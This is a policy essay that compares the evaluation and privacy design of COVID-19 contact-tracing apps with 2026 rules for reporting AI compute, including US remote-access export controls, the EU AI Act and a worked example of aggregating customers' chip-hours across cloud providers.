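The evidence that the app warned the right people is firmer. On most days, users who had recently received a warning had more than three times the odds of reporting a positive test that other users had. The ratio never fell below 2.4, and it peaked at 77 in May 2021, when infections were rare. When infections are common, people without a warning are also more likely to have the virus, so the ratio falls even if the app works equally well. Changes in testing probably explain part of the peak too. From 27 April 2021 the app advised users to book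 a test after an exposure warning, and until that spring contacts without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test, so some of the infections found in May might have gone unnoticed a few months earlier.

During the "pingdemic" of June and July 2021, the ratio dropped as infections and warnings surged. Kendall and colleagues suspected that some people deleted the app after a warning and then tested positive, so their infections never appeared in the data. By 24 September, active users had fallen from 18 million to 14.6 million.

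Cases in England and Wales also fell steeply right after the surge in warnings. Some researchers have suggested that the warnings helped cause the fall by keeping many people at home at once. Kendall and colleagues thought this was worth investigating but did not estimate the effect. If the suggestion is right, the app may have been most useful during the same period when annoyed users were abandoning it.

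### Who evaluated the app

Most of the people who produced these estimates had worked on the app or advised the government about it. Twelve of the 13 researchers on Wymant and colleagues' paper declared such a tie. One was the app's lead scientist, three worked on its data analytics, and eight had advised the health department. The department ran the app, controlled the data, paid for part of the research and led the publicity for the results in the UK. Kendall and colleagues included researchers from the UK Health Security Agency and an employee of Zühlke, the company that helped develop the app.

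The same academic proposed the UK's digital contact-tracing programme, helped to design it and then analysed it, according to their witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

These ties don't make the results wrong. The first study was peer reviewed at *Nature*, and the team published their code and tried only one way of grouping areas by earlier cases, so that they could not pick the most flattering result. But both studies required many judgements about poorly measured quantities, such as how many people stayed at home, and researchers who believe in an app may make those judgements in its favour. Outsiders also need permission to use the detailed data.

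Independent reviewers have been more cautious. In its 2023 policy briefing *Answers in the App Store?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, found limited evidence on how the UK's apps changed people's behaviour. It also found no comprehensive evaluation from the point of view of local health staff, and too little evidence on how the apps compared with other measures. It asked whether governments had pursued apps at the expense of manual tracing. The estimates of cases averted can't answer that question, because they compare the app with no app, not with other uses of the same money and staff.

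The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio, the inquiry found that digitally excluded groups had trouble using the apps, and that people who had to isolate got too little financial and practical help. This lack of help would have limited the apps' effect, however quickly their warnings arrived.

### Spain and Switzerland

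In July 2020 Spain tested its decentralized app on La Gomera, one of the Canary Islands, with simulated infections. The organizers could choose who was "infected" and see whom the app warned. In a real outbreak, it is hard to tell how many people an app misses because nobody knows exactly who is infected.

*A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps based on the COVID-19* (Hernández-Orallo, Manzoni and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a trial in which 33% of the population adopted the app and it detected only 10% of potential cases. If people mix evenly, both people have the app in 11% of contacts (0.33²), so the result fits the rule that coverage depends on the square of adoption. The trial involved no actual virus, so it couldn't show how many infections such warnings prevent.

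Modelling by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a gloomier picture than the British studies. They concluded that an app could control an outbreak by itself only if more than 80% of people used it, and that at around 60% it would have to be combined with other measures. They put actual use at about 20%. Their conclusion is consistent with the British estimates, because an app can avert many cases in a large epidemic without coming close to ending it.

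Troncoso and colleagues, who designed the protocol behind the Swiss app, summarized studies of apps in at least three countries, including Switzerland and the UK. People warned by the apps were about as likely to be infected as those found by human tracers. The apps also reached people whom patients had not named, and warned contacts outside the patient's household sooner than tracers did. Speed matters less within a household because people there usually hear about a positive test straight away.

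A study of patients and their contacts in Zurich also linked app warnings to an earlier start of quarantine. But people who install an app and act on its warnings may be more careful, and might have quarantined early anyway. The app's contribution there was modest: in September 2020 the information line recommended quarantine to about one person for every two patients who entered a code.

### Whether centralized apps did better

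White and van Basshuysen had expected central matching to control the virus better. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also considered it more effective, arguing that a decentralized app relies on users to check for an exposure and report it to the health authority. But apps on the Apple–Google framework showed warnings automatically, and the researchers assume in their own model that both kinds of app do so. The systems differed after the warning, when tracers using BlueTrace could contact Ben themselves but those in a decentralized system had to wait for him to call.

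The results from countries with centralized apps can't show whether this made a difference. An evaluation of Britain's Isle of Wight trial found that the island's epidemic improved markedly, but according to Kendall and colleagues there were no data to separate the centralized app's effect from that of the rest of the test-and-trace programme. Singapore's government reported much faster contact tracing, but that figure doesn't measure infections, and it also covers the national check-in system.

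France and Australia show how much else differed between countries:

- **Adoption.** In autumn 2020 only about 3% of people in France used the national app. If they mixed evenly with everyone else, both people had it in about one contact in 1,100, so the app would have had almost no effect with either design.
- **Case numbers.** About 28% of Australians used COVIDSafe, the same share as in England and Wales, but Australia had far fewer infections in 2020. Few users could test positive and set off a search for contacts, and human tracers had more time for each patient.
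- **Bluetooth.** Because of Apple's limits, Britain's centralized app missed nearly all contacts on iPhones. A poor result for a centralized app may therefore say more about Apple's rules than about central matching.
- **Testing.** Neither kind of app can warn anyone about an infection that no test has found, and countries differed in who could get a test and how long the result took.

A fair comparison would need two apps with the same access to Bluetooth, in similar populations with similar outbreaks. Without such a comparison, the best guide is Wymant and colleagues' model of how improvements would have changed the number of cases in November and December 2020. They estimated that cases would have been a further 24% lower if app use had been 20 percentage points higher, about 7% lower if compliance with quarantine had been 20 points higher, and 3.6% lower if test results had arrived a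 day sooner.

A centralized app's clearest advantage is compliance. By these figures, though, an app that raised compliance by 20 percentage points would lose the entire benefit if it also deterred five or six percent of the population from using it.

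## What compute-reporting rules ask for in 2026

Health authorities needed an app because nobody had a record of who had met whom, but compute providers already record who rents their chips for billing. So a government that wants to know about large uses of AI computing has to decide which of these records it needs and who should check them. The main US rule now in force requires data-center operators and chip exporters to find out where their customers are based and who owns them. The EU and some US states instead place duties on the companies that develop AI models.

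### What a compute provider can see

A cloud company that rents out AI chips knows the name on the account, who pays the bills, and which internet addresses the customer logs in from. It also knows what type of chips the customer rented, how many, for how long, and how fast the connections between them are.

From this it can calculate an upper limit on the customer's computing. Suppose a company rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training AI models:

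`1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 operations`

With 8-bit numbers the limit would be twice as high. The true total is lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but the provider can calculate the limit without looking at the customer's work.

The provider usually doesn't see the customer's code or data, or know what they are for. It controls the machines and could sometimes look, but contracts and security practices normally prevent this, and some chips can encrypt data while processing it. Patterns of use offer clues about the purpose. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with its users. But a long scientific simulation can look much like training.

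A data-center company that rents out only space and electricity may know how much power a tenant uses but not which chips the tenant has installed. If a cloud company rents chips to a reseller, the reseller's customers may not appear in the cloud company's records. No provider can see what its customers rent elsewhere.

### The US rule on remote access

For years, US export controls applied to shipping chips but not to renting them out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, concluded in 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

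From 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or transfer them abroad, if the exporter or transferor knows that they will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

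Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

`1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip`

`12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips`

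So 758 H200s just pass the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so 334 of those are enough. A large AI developer uses far more chips than this, but the threshold is well beyond what a private individual would rent. If an H200 cost $3 an hour, 758 of them would cost about $20 million a year.

Operators have to count chips across all "linked data centers" toward the threshold, so they can't avoid it by splitting chips among linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 400 H200s at each of two linked sites, the operator has to count all 800.

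TPP measures the maximum speed of chips rather than the amount of computation they perform. A company that rented 700 H200s would stay below the US threshold, but could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 16-bit operations by running them at 40% of their top speed for two years. That is more than the EU's threshold for the most capable AI models. Another company could pass the US threshold with 758 chips and use them only for small experiments. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to limit access to powerful machines, but it doesn't detect large training runs well.

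### What operators have to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls any part of a customer, even through other companies. This requirement is broader than the licence test. If a Chinese investor owns 20% of a Singaporean company with no parent, the data center must look into that stake, but the stake alone doesn't make the company Chinese for licensing purposes.

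Exporters were already supposed to make similar checks before selling chips. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in the listed countries. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) responded by advising exporters to investigate their customers' corporate structure thoroughly. The November rule extends this kind of check to customers who never take possession of a chip.

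The licence requirement depends on what a company knows, but a company can't escape it by choosing not to look. US export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and allow officials to infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. DP-3T's designers protected contact records by keeping them off the server, but a cloud company that deleted its customers' ownership details could not use the missing data as a defence.

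The check also has to continue after the chips arrive. If a data center later starts providing significant computing power to companies in the listed group, its owner or operator needs a licence even if someone else bought the chips. Data centers that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions".

Exporters generally have to keep transaction records for five years, so officials can ask for them later. But the remote-access control works mainly through licences, not regular reports on all customers. A data center that finds no listed-country companies among its customers doesn't need to apply for a licence, and the government doesn't receive its customer list. A separate provision of the rule does require reports. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand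 and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but they can supply US-headquartered companies there without one if they report the transactions.

In an earlier rule, issued in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider applications to sell certain chips to China, including the H200, case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to list certain remote users, and its conditions include know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

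### Where the November rule is unclear

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. Operators usually can't see whether a customer's work qualifies for this exemption, and the same chips can run a recommender system and later train a language model. To rely on the exemption, an operator would have to trust the customer's description, monitor the work or restrict what the customer can run.

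It is also unclear whether customers' chips should be counted separately or together. The rule's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H200s from the same data center would be well below the threshold individually but above it together. Even if each customer is counted separately, an operator would probably have to check whether several small customers belong to the same parent, which would extend the ownership checks to many customers who rent only a few chips.

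Morrison Foerster identified the threshold and the method for adding up linked data centers as key issues for companies to raise with the bureau. The firm also suggested that operators consider separating the computing they provide to listed-country customers from the rest. This might keep the two groups of chips from counting as one system, but the operator would have to label each customer by nationality of ownership.

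The bureau also made claims about the legal status of earlier remote access by Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster called "significant but contestable". Data center operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore face questions about services they thought were lawful.

Data centers inside the United States appear to be largely outside the rule. The rule requires a licence to export a chip, or to change its use or user within a foreign country, and its aim, according to the introduction, is to control computing power in foreign data centers. On this reading, a Chinese company would not need a licence under this provision to rent the same computing power from a data center in Virginia.

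The Commerce Department issued the rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and the bureau could still change the details.

### Earlier American proposals

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer's order could be used to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

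A second proposal, in September 2024, would have required US companies to tell the bureau every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or owned a computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 50,000 to 100,000 H200s, depending on the number format. The bureau could then have asked the companies how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found.

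Neither proposal became a final rule under President Biden. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for the reports on large training runs. The November 2026 rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's administration issued in its last days. The Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the government never enforced it.

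California's legislature also passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required compute providers to check any customer using enough computing power to train a very large model. The provider would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would have made providers ask about purposes they didn't otherwise know, although a customer could have lied.

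### Duties on AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires reports from developers, who know what they are training. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers often know in advance because they have to reserve chips long before a large training run.

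The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm across the EU). If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of computing used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

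California uses training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate, but doesn't ask them to report it. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A similar New York law with the same compute threshold takes effect on 1 January 2027.

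A developer's own report can be more accurate than a provider's estimate, because the developer can add up work done on several clouds and leave out failed experiments. But an accurate report depends on the developer being honest and choosing to file one. A provider's records could reveal a large customer that had not notified anyone, yet neither the EU's notification duty nor California's law requires providers to send those records for comparison.

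### The question behind each rule

DP-3T's designers asked how little data could show whether a user had been near someone infected. The table applies the same test to the compute-reporting rules.

| Rule | What the authority needs to know | What the rule collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Is a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from listed countries? | Operators and exporters gather headquarters and ownership details; the government sees licence applications |
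| US rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Will anyone without permission use these chips remotely? | A list of certain remote users, and customer checks |
| US cloud proposal, January 2024 | Is a foreign customer using American servers for cyberattacks or to train a dangerous model? | Identity and payment details of every foreign cloud customer, and reports on some training runs |
| US reporting proposal, September 2024 | Who is training, or could soon train, a model above 10^26 operations? | Quarterly reports on plans and clusters, followed by questions about security and safety tests |
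| EU AI Act | Has a model's training passed 10^25 operations? | A notification with supporting information, and documentation on request |
| California's SB 53 | Is a developer of very large models managing catastrophic risks? | Published safety plans and incident reports, but no compute figures |

Of these rules, the January 2024 proposal went furthest beyond the data needed to answer its question. Providers would have had to identify all their foreign cloud customers, most of whom run websites or business software and will never train a large model. The EU's notification stays much closer to what its question requires, although the Commission can later request documents that serve a wider purpose.

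The November rule's question has a yes-or-no answer for each data center, which an operator could in principle work out from its own records. The government doesn't collect every customer's details, but operators have to gather more information about ownership than the answer requires. If the answer is yes, the government needs more information to decide on a licence, such as who the customer is and what it plans to do.

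### Objections to disclosure

Cloud companies and their trade associations opposed the January 2024 proposal partly because it would have required them to collect personal data about customers who had done nothing suspicious. They warned that this could conflict with foreign privacy laws and drive customers to competitors abroad. Privacy advocates added that providers would have to check everyone to identify foreign customers, so Americans would also have lost the ability to rent a server anonymously, including journalists and dissidents who need to publish without giving their names.

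These objections apply less to the November rule, because hardly anyone needs 758 H200s to publish anonymously. But the penalties for missing a hidden parent company give operators a reason to collect too much, and the objections would become stronger if operators started demanding ownership documents from every small customer.

For AI developers, the larger concern is trade secrets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the hardware and the amount of computing used in training out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. A rival could use a record of how many chips a developer has reserved, and from what date, to estimate the size and rough release date of the developer's next model. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already hold such records about some of their competitors, since they both rent out chips and develop AI models. Reporting to a government would create another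 copy of this information that someone could steal or leak.

The laws address this mostly through confidentiality rules. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and California lets developers remove them from the documents they publish. The bureau's request for comments on the November rule also lets a company mark part of its submission as business confidential if it explains why and supplies a public version. All these protections govern what officials may do with information once they have it. Singapore gave TraceTogether's users the same kind of protection and had to rewrite it after it emerged that the police had access to the data.

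## Which parts of the design carry over to compute reporting

The apps found a few important events without giving an authority everyone's records. To do the same for computing, an authority could publish a criterion and have each compute provider check its own customers against it and report only the matches. Two proposals came close to this. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that US providers identify their largest customers and report those that fitted a "high-risk" profile set by the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

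Both papers drew their lessons largely from banking. Unless a source is named, the comparisons with contact-tracing apps below are inferences from how the apps worked, as are the worked example and its numbers.

### A scheme that reports only matches

Suppose the authority wants the name of every customer whose rented chips could have performed more than 10^25 operations in the past year. Providers bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour, so they can check this from their invoices. For Nvidia's H200 chip at top speed:

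`9.89 × 10^14 operations a second × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3.56 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour`

`10^25 / (3.56 × 10^18) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours`

At $3 per chip-hour, a customer would have to spend about $8.4 million to reach the threshold. Three providers, called North, East and West, have thousands of small customers and the three customers listed in this table. The figures are in millions of chip-hours.

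| Customer | North | East | West | Total | Share of threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larkspur | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 125% |
| Orchard | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 114% |
| Pinewood | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5% |

North reports Larkspur. All three providers check their records correctly, but none reports Orchard, which the scheme was meant to find, because Orchard uses only 43% of the threshold at North and less at the other two. Egan and Heim suggested that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold, but Orchard would not trigger those either. Orchard may not be hiding anything, since a company might use three providers because no single one had enough free chips.

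In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing AI chips by how ready they are for use. He considers providers' billing records ready now, but notes that they don't show a customer's total use across providers or the chips the customer owns. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 has a similar gap because it adds up chips only across "linked data centers", and three unrelated providers' sites would not ordinarily count as linked.

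Heim and colleagues thought this gap mattered less than it seems, because a new generation of AI models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models need, a developer would have to divide the next model among more than ten providers to stay below it everywhere, and few providers have enough chips. This is a good argument about the very largest training runs, but it doesn't help with Orchard, which is only 14% over the threshold. It also gets weaker as the largest models exceed a fixed threshold by more.

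### Finding the customer that no provider can see

To find Orchard, someone has to add up its use at all three providers. They can do this with a shared identifier or with a joint computation.

With a shared identifier, each provider sends a central body a code for each large customer and the number of chip-hours the customer used. The body adds up the entries with the same code. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which providers would report large workloads to each other or to a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of legal names.

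The identifiers would protect customers only weakly. If each code were a hash of the company's registration number, anyone could hash every number in the public company register and look for a match. The providers could add a secret key before hashing, but anyone who obtained the key could decode the whole list, as Singapore's government could decode any TraceTogether code. Even without names, a list of the largest users of AI chips would be easy to compare with news about AI companies.

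A joint computation would avoid creating the list. Egan and Heim mentioned one building block, private set intersection, which lets two organizations find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. By itself it doesn't suit compute reporting, because it would tell North and East that they both serve Orchard but not how much Orchard uses in total. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) concerns a variant that finds entries appearing on at least a set number of lists. This suits network security, where an address that attacks several networks is suspicious. In compute reporting, it would flag tiny Pinewood, which has two providers, before Larkspur, which has one.

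The providers need a method that adds. It could work as follows:

1. The providers agree on one identifier for each customer, such as the registration number of its ultimate parent company.
2. They use a private matching method to line up their records for the same customer.
3. Each provider splits the customer's chip-hours into random shares, as American phones did with their statistics, and sends the shares to computers run by separate organizations.
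4. Those computers add up the shares, compare the hidden total with the threshold and reveal only the names of customers above it.

The authority would learn that Orchard and Larkspur passed the threshold, but not by how much or which providers they used. It would learn nothing about Pinewood. As with the American statistics, this privacy depends on the organizations not pooling their shares.

Financial investigators face a similar problem, because a money launderer's transactions may look harmless to each bank on its own. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) describes ways to match records of the same person or company across institutions without disclosing the underlying data to any of them. According to the paper, distributing encrypted data among several organizations complicates the work. Compute reporting should be easier in one respect, because there are far fewer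 large cloud providers than banks.

Small customers could stay out of the process. A customer that passes the threshold across three providers must use at least a third of the threshold amount at one of them, so a provider would need to start a joint check only for customers above that level. Orchard, which uses 43% of the threshold amount at North, would qualify. With ten providers, the level would be a tenth of the threshold, which is still about $840,000 a year at $3 per chip-hour.

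Competition law could be an obstacle. Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust rules might stop competing providers from sharing customer information, though they noted authorities had accepted well-designed sharing of cyber threat information. A joint computation should raise fewer concerns than a shared list, because North would not learn what Orchard buys from East.

Either method works only if the three providers recognize Orchard as the same customer. They have to establish a customer's identity before cryptography can protect it during the check. If Orchard rents under the names of three subsidiaries, the providers have to trace each one to the parent. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least 25%. Heim and colleagues added that AI could make false identity documents more convincing.

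### Why this is easier than finding clusters

Orchard is hard to find because no single provider has all the records. Decentralized apps could not recognize a cluster of infections for much the same reason, since no single phone had all the records. White and van Basshuysen thought that apps needed a central server to recognize clusters. Compute providers need a lasting identifier for each customer, but they don't need to put everyone's records on one server.

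Orchard's total is the sum of three numbers, which gives a clear answer, whereas a handful of contacts gives only weak evidence of a cluster. A few providers with permanent staff and reliable computers can also run a joint computation that would be very difficult for millions of phones, many of which are switched off or out of range at any moment.

Finding a training run that has been divided up is harder than finding a customer's total use. Seferis and Fist propose that providers sort workloads into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training" by size, speed and how fast data moves between machines. Providers would then combine each customer's possible training workloads, including those that ran one after another, and flag the customer for inspection if together they exceeded a limit. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs.

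Researchers disagree about how well such methods will keep up with changes in training. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain that newer training methods can cut communication between sites by up to a factor of 500, which makes a run easier to divide. They thought work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to address the risk. Seferis and Fist argue that large runs would still be detectable, but acknowledge that future training methods could defeat their approach. A chip-hour total doesn't have this weakness, because it stays the same however the customer divides the work.

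Its disadvantage is that it also counts work that isn't training. Egan and Heim noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as training it, because developers run many experiments. If Orchard used everything it rented to develop one model, the training run might have used only 2.8 to 5.7 × 10^24 operations, well below 10^25. Or Orchard might have spent the year running a chatbot. A match would be a reason to ask Orchard what it was doing, just as an app warning was a reason to take a test.

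Automatic classification would not remove the need to ask customers. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software recognized AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but warn that a 5% error rate might be too high for reporting customers to a regulator. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large workloads are training runs of interest, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag about 10 training runs of interest and about 50 other workloads. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to mislead it.

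### Matching on behalf of someone else

In the decentralized apps, local matching helped the phone's owner. A warning could lead Ben to take a test and protect his family, so he had no reason to tamper with the app to avoid warnings. Orchard gains little from a match and may face questions, delays or a licence requirement. North also gains little, since Orchard is a valuable customer. A compute scheme therefore can't rely on the goodwill that DP-3T's designers assumed when they let people decide what to do after a warning.

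Local matching also protects Orchard less than it protected Ben. Ben's contact records stayed on a phone he owned, whereas Orchard's billing records are already with North, which may compete with it. The check prevents the government from building another copy, but it doesn't stop North's staff from using the information. It would help if the law barred providers from using information gathered for the check in their own AI businesses.

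Customers need to know the criterion, and outsiders need it to judge whether an authority is collecting too much, but publishing a threshold also lets customers see how much they can rent without a report. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Egan and Heim describe how some customers began splitting large transactions to avoid this. A joint check makes dividing purchases among providers less useful. Customers can still stay just below the total, though those who do have used less computing.

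### Reports that leave something out

Upload authorization codes protected the apps against false reports of infection. But in compute reporting, the most harmful false report is one that leaves out a customer. The codes could not prevent omissions, because nobody could tell when an infected user had chosen not to upload.

According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim recommended similar fines for compute providers, along with spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

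The authority could also check whether a provider's figures add up. Suppose North owns 10,000 H200s, which provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If its records show that customers used 65 million and that chips were idle or under repair for 15 million, 7.6 million are unaccounted for. That is 2.7 times the threshold for one customer, so an inspector would know to ask for an explanation.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a stronger version of this "compute accounting". A developer would prove privately that none of its workloads contributed to a training run above the threshold, and that those workloads together account for the full capacity of its data centers. The developer could then show that no relevant event took place, which the apps could not do. But the proof depends on accurate figures for each workload. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*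 (2025) warns that an operator could overstate the computing used by declared workloads, which would leave capacity for undeclared ones.

Researchers are therefore looking for evidence that doesn't come from the operator:

- **Electricity.** Every operation uses energy, so a data center's power use limits how much computing it can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper limit on hidden computing from power measurements, and treats it as an open question how much such measurements can reveal about an operator who tries to deceive. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.
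- **Network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that an inspector can later check whether the operator ran anything undeclared. The design is schematic and doesn't deal with clusters that the operator has kept secret.
- **The chips themselves.** Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence because Nvidia built them for debugging and operators can reach them through the chip's internal software. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

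Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies to report their own compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. He argues that oversight equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. International inspectors monitor nuclear material this way.

Until better tools exist, a scheme would depend on audits, inspections and staff willing to report their employer. These safeguards matter most when the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues warned that such pairs have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. In the worked example, North has to decide whether to report a customer, and it would also have to decide whether to report itself if it trained its own models.

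### Compulsory participation and its borders

Low adoption limited every contact-tracing app and was their biggest weakness. Compute reporting can largely avoid this problem within one country, because a law can require every compute provider there to take part, and a provider can check a customer without the customer installing anything.

The same problem arises if one provider, say West, is in a country that doesn't take part. North and East can then find only 2.3 million of Orchard's chip-hours, or 82% of the threshold. If North were missing instead, the other two would find 71%. The absence of any one provider would hide Orchard, even though each supplies less than half of its computing. Heim and colleagues feared that strict rules in one country would also push customers and providers to other countries, and called for an international body like the one that coordinates rules against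 money laundering.

Compulsory reporting would also make it more important to limit what providers collect, because companies that need large numbers of AI chips could not opt out the way people could decline to install an app. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that customer checks for cloud services conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that monitoring customers' activity would be legal and commercially viable at the necessary scale.

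Heim and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the largest AI customers are companies and that laws such as the GDPR mainly protect individuals. That answers much of the objection but not all of it, because the details that Egan and Heim suggested collecting about owners and key staff include dates of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers. A high threshold would keep the number of people affected small.

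### Too few customers to hide among

A patient who uploaded keys was one of thousands, and the American statistics system hid each phone among many others. There are too few very large customers of AI chips to hide any one of them this way. Suppose an authority publishes only the number of customers above the threshold, and that number rises from three to four in the month a well-known company opens a new cluster. Competitors could easily guess that the company is the fourth customer.

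Random noise doesn't solve this. In a standard method, noise that gives each customer a reasonable level of protection (ε = 1) has a typical size of about 1.4. That wouldn't matter for a count of 100,000 warned phones, but a count of three could easily be published as two or five, which would tell the public very little.

The authority needs to know who a customer is to ask questions or require a licence, so it makes more sense to give up on anonymity for customers above the threshold and limit what else the authority learns about them. A yes-or-no answer reveals less than a total, and a quarterly report reveals less than an immediate one about the timing of a new model. Customers below the threshold can keep much stronger protection. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, because the largest AI projects cost so much more than ordinary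 ones. If they are right, there will be few borderline cases like Orchard, and nearly all customers can stay out of the reports.

### Chipmakers and cloud companies as gatekeepers

Governments found in 2020 that they could not run an effective app on iPhones without Apple's cooperation. Compute reporting could create a similar dependence. If a scheme relies on meters inside chips, the chip's designer has to build them and decides what they measure. If it relies on cloud records, a few large providers will shape the software and the forms, and may treat their own AI projects more leniently than their customers'.

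A current dispute in the United States shows how this can begin. The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips stay in authorized locations. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The group replies that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. Apple also cited privacy when it refused to open iPhones' Bluetooth to centralized apps. In both cases, a company raised a real security concern about a feature that only it could supply.

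The US government has more leverage over Nvidia than France had over Apple. Nvidia needs licences to export its best chips to many countries, so the government can make Nvidia's cooperation a condition of sales. Other governments have less influence. Heim and colleagues discussed giving countries access to advanced chips only if they adopt oversight rules, but warned that this could damage the American chip industry. Such a policy might get more countries to join, but the United States would set the terms for them and be no more accountable to their voters than Apple was to the French.

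Rules can also strengthen the large providers they are meant to control, because those providers can easily afford lawyers and auditors, while small ones may not be able to. Heim and colleagues therefore suggested that public agencies set the technical standards and support open-source tools.

### Measuring results and setting an end date

Health authorities added much of their evaluation after the apps had launched, but the designers of a compute-reporting scheme could decide before launch how to measure success. They might count how many matches led to an important finding, a measure similar to the apps' secondary attack rate.

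They would also need to know what the scheme misses. Spain tested its app with simulated infections. An authority could similarly have a test customer rent chips from several providers and see whether anyone reports it. The authority could also compare the matches with the notifications that AI developers have to file in the EU.

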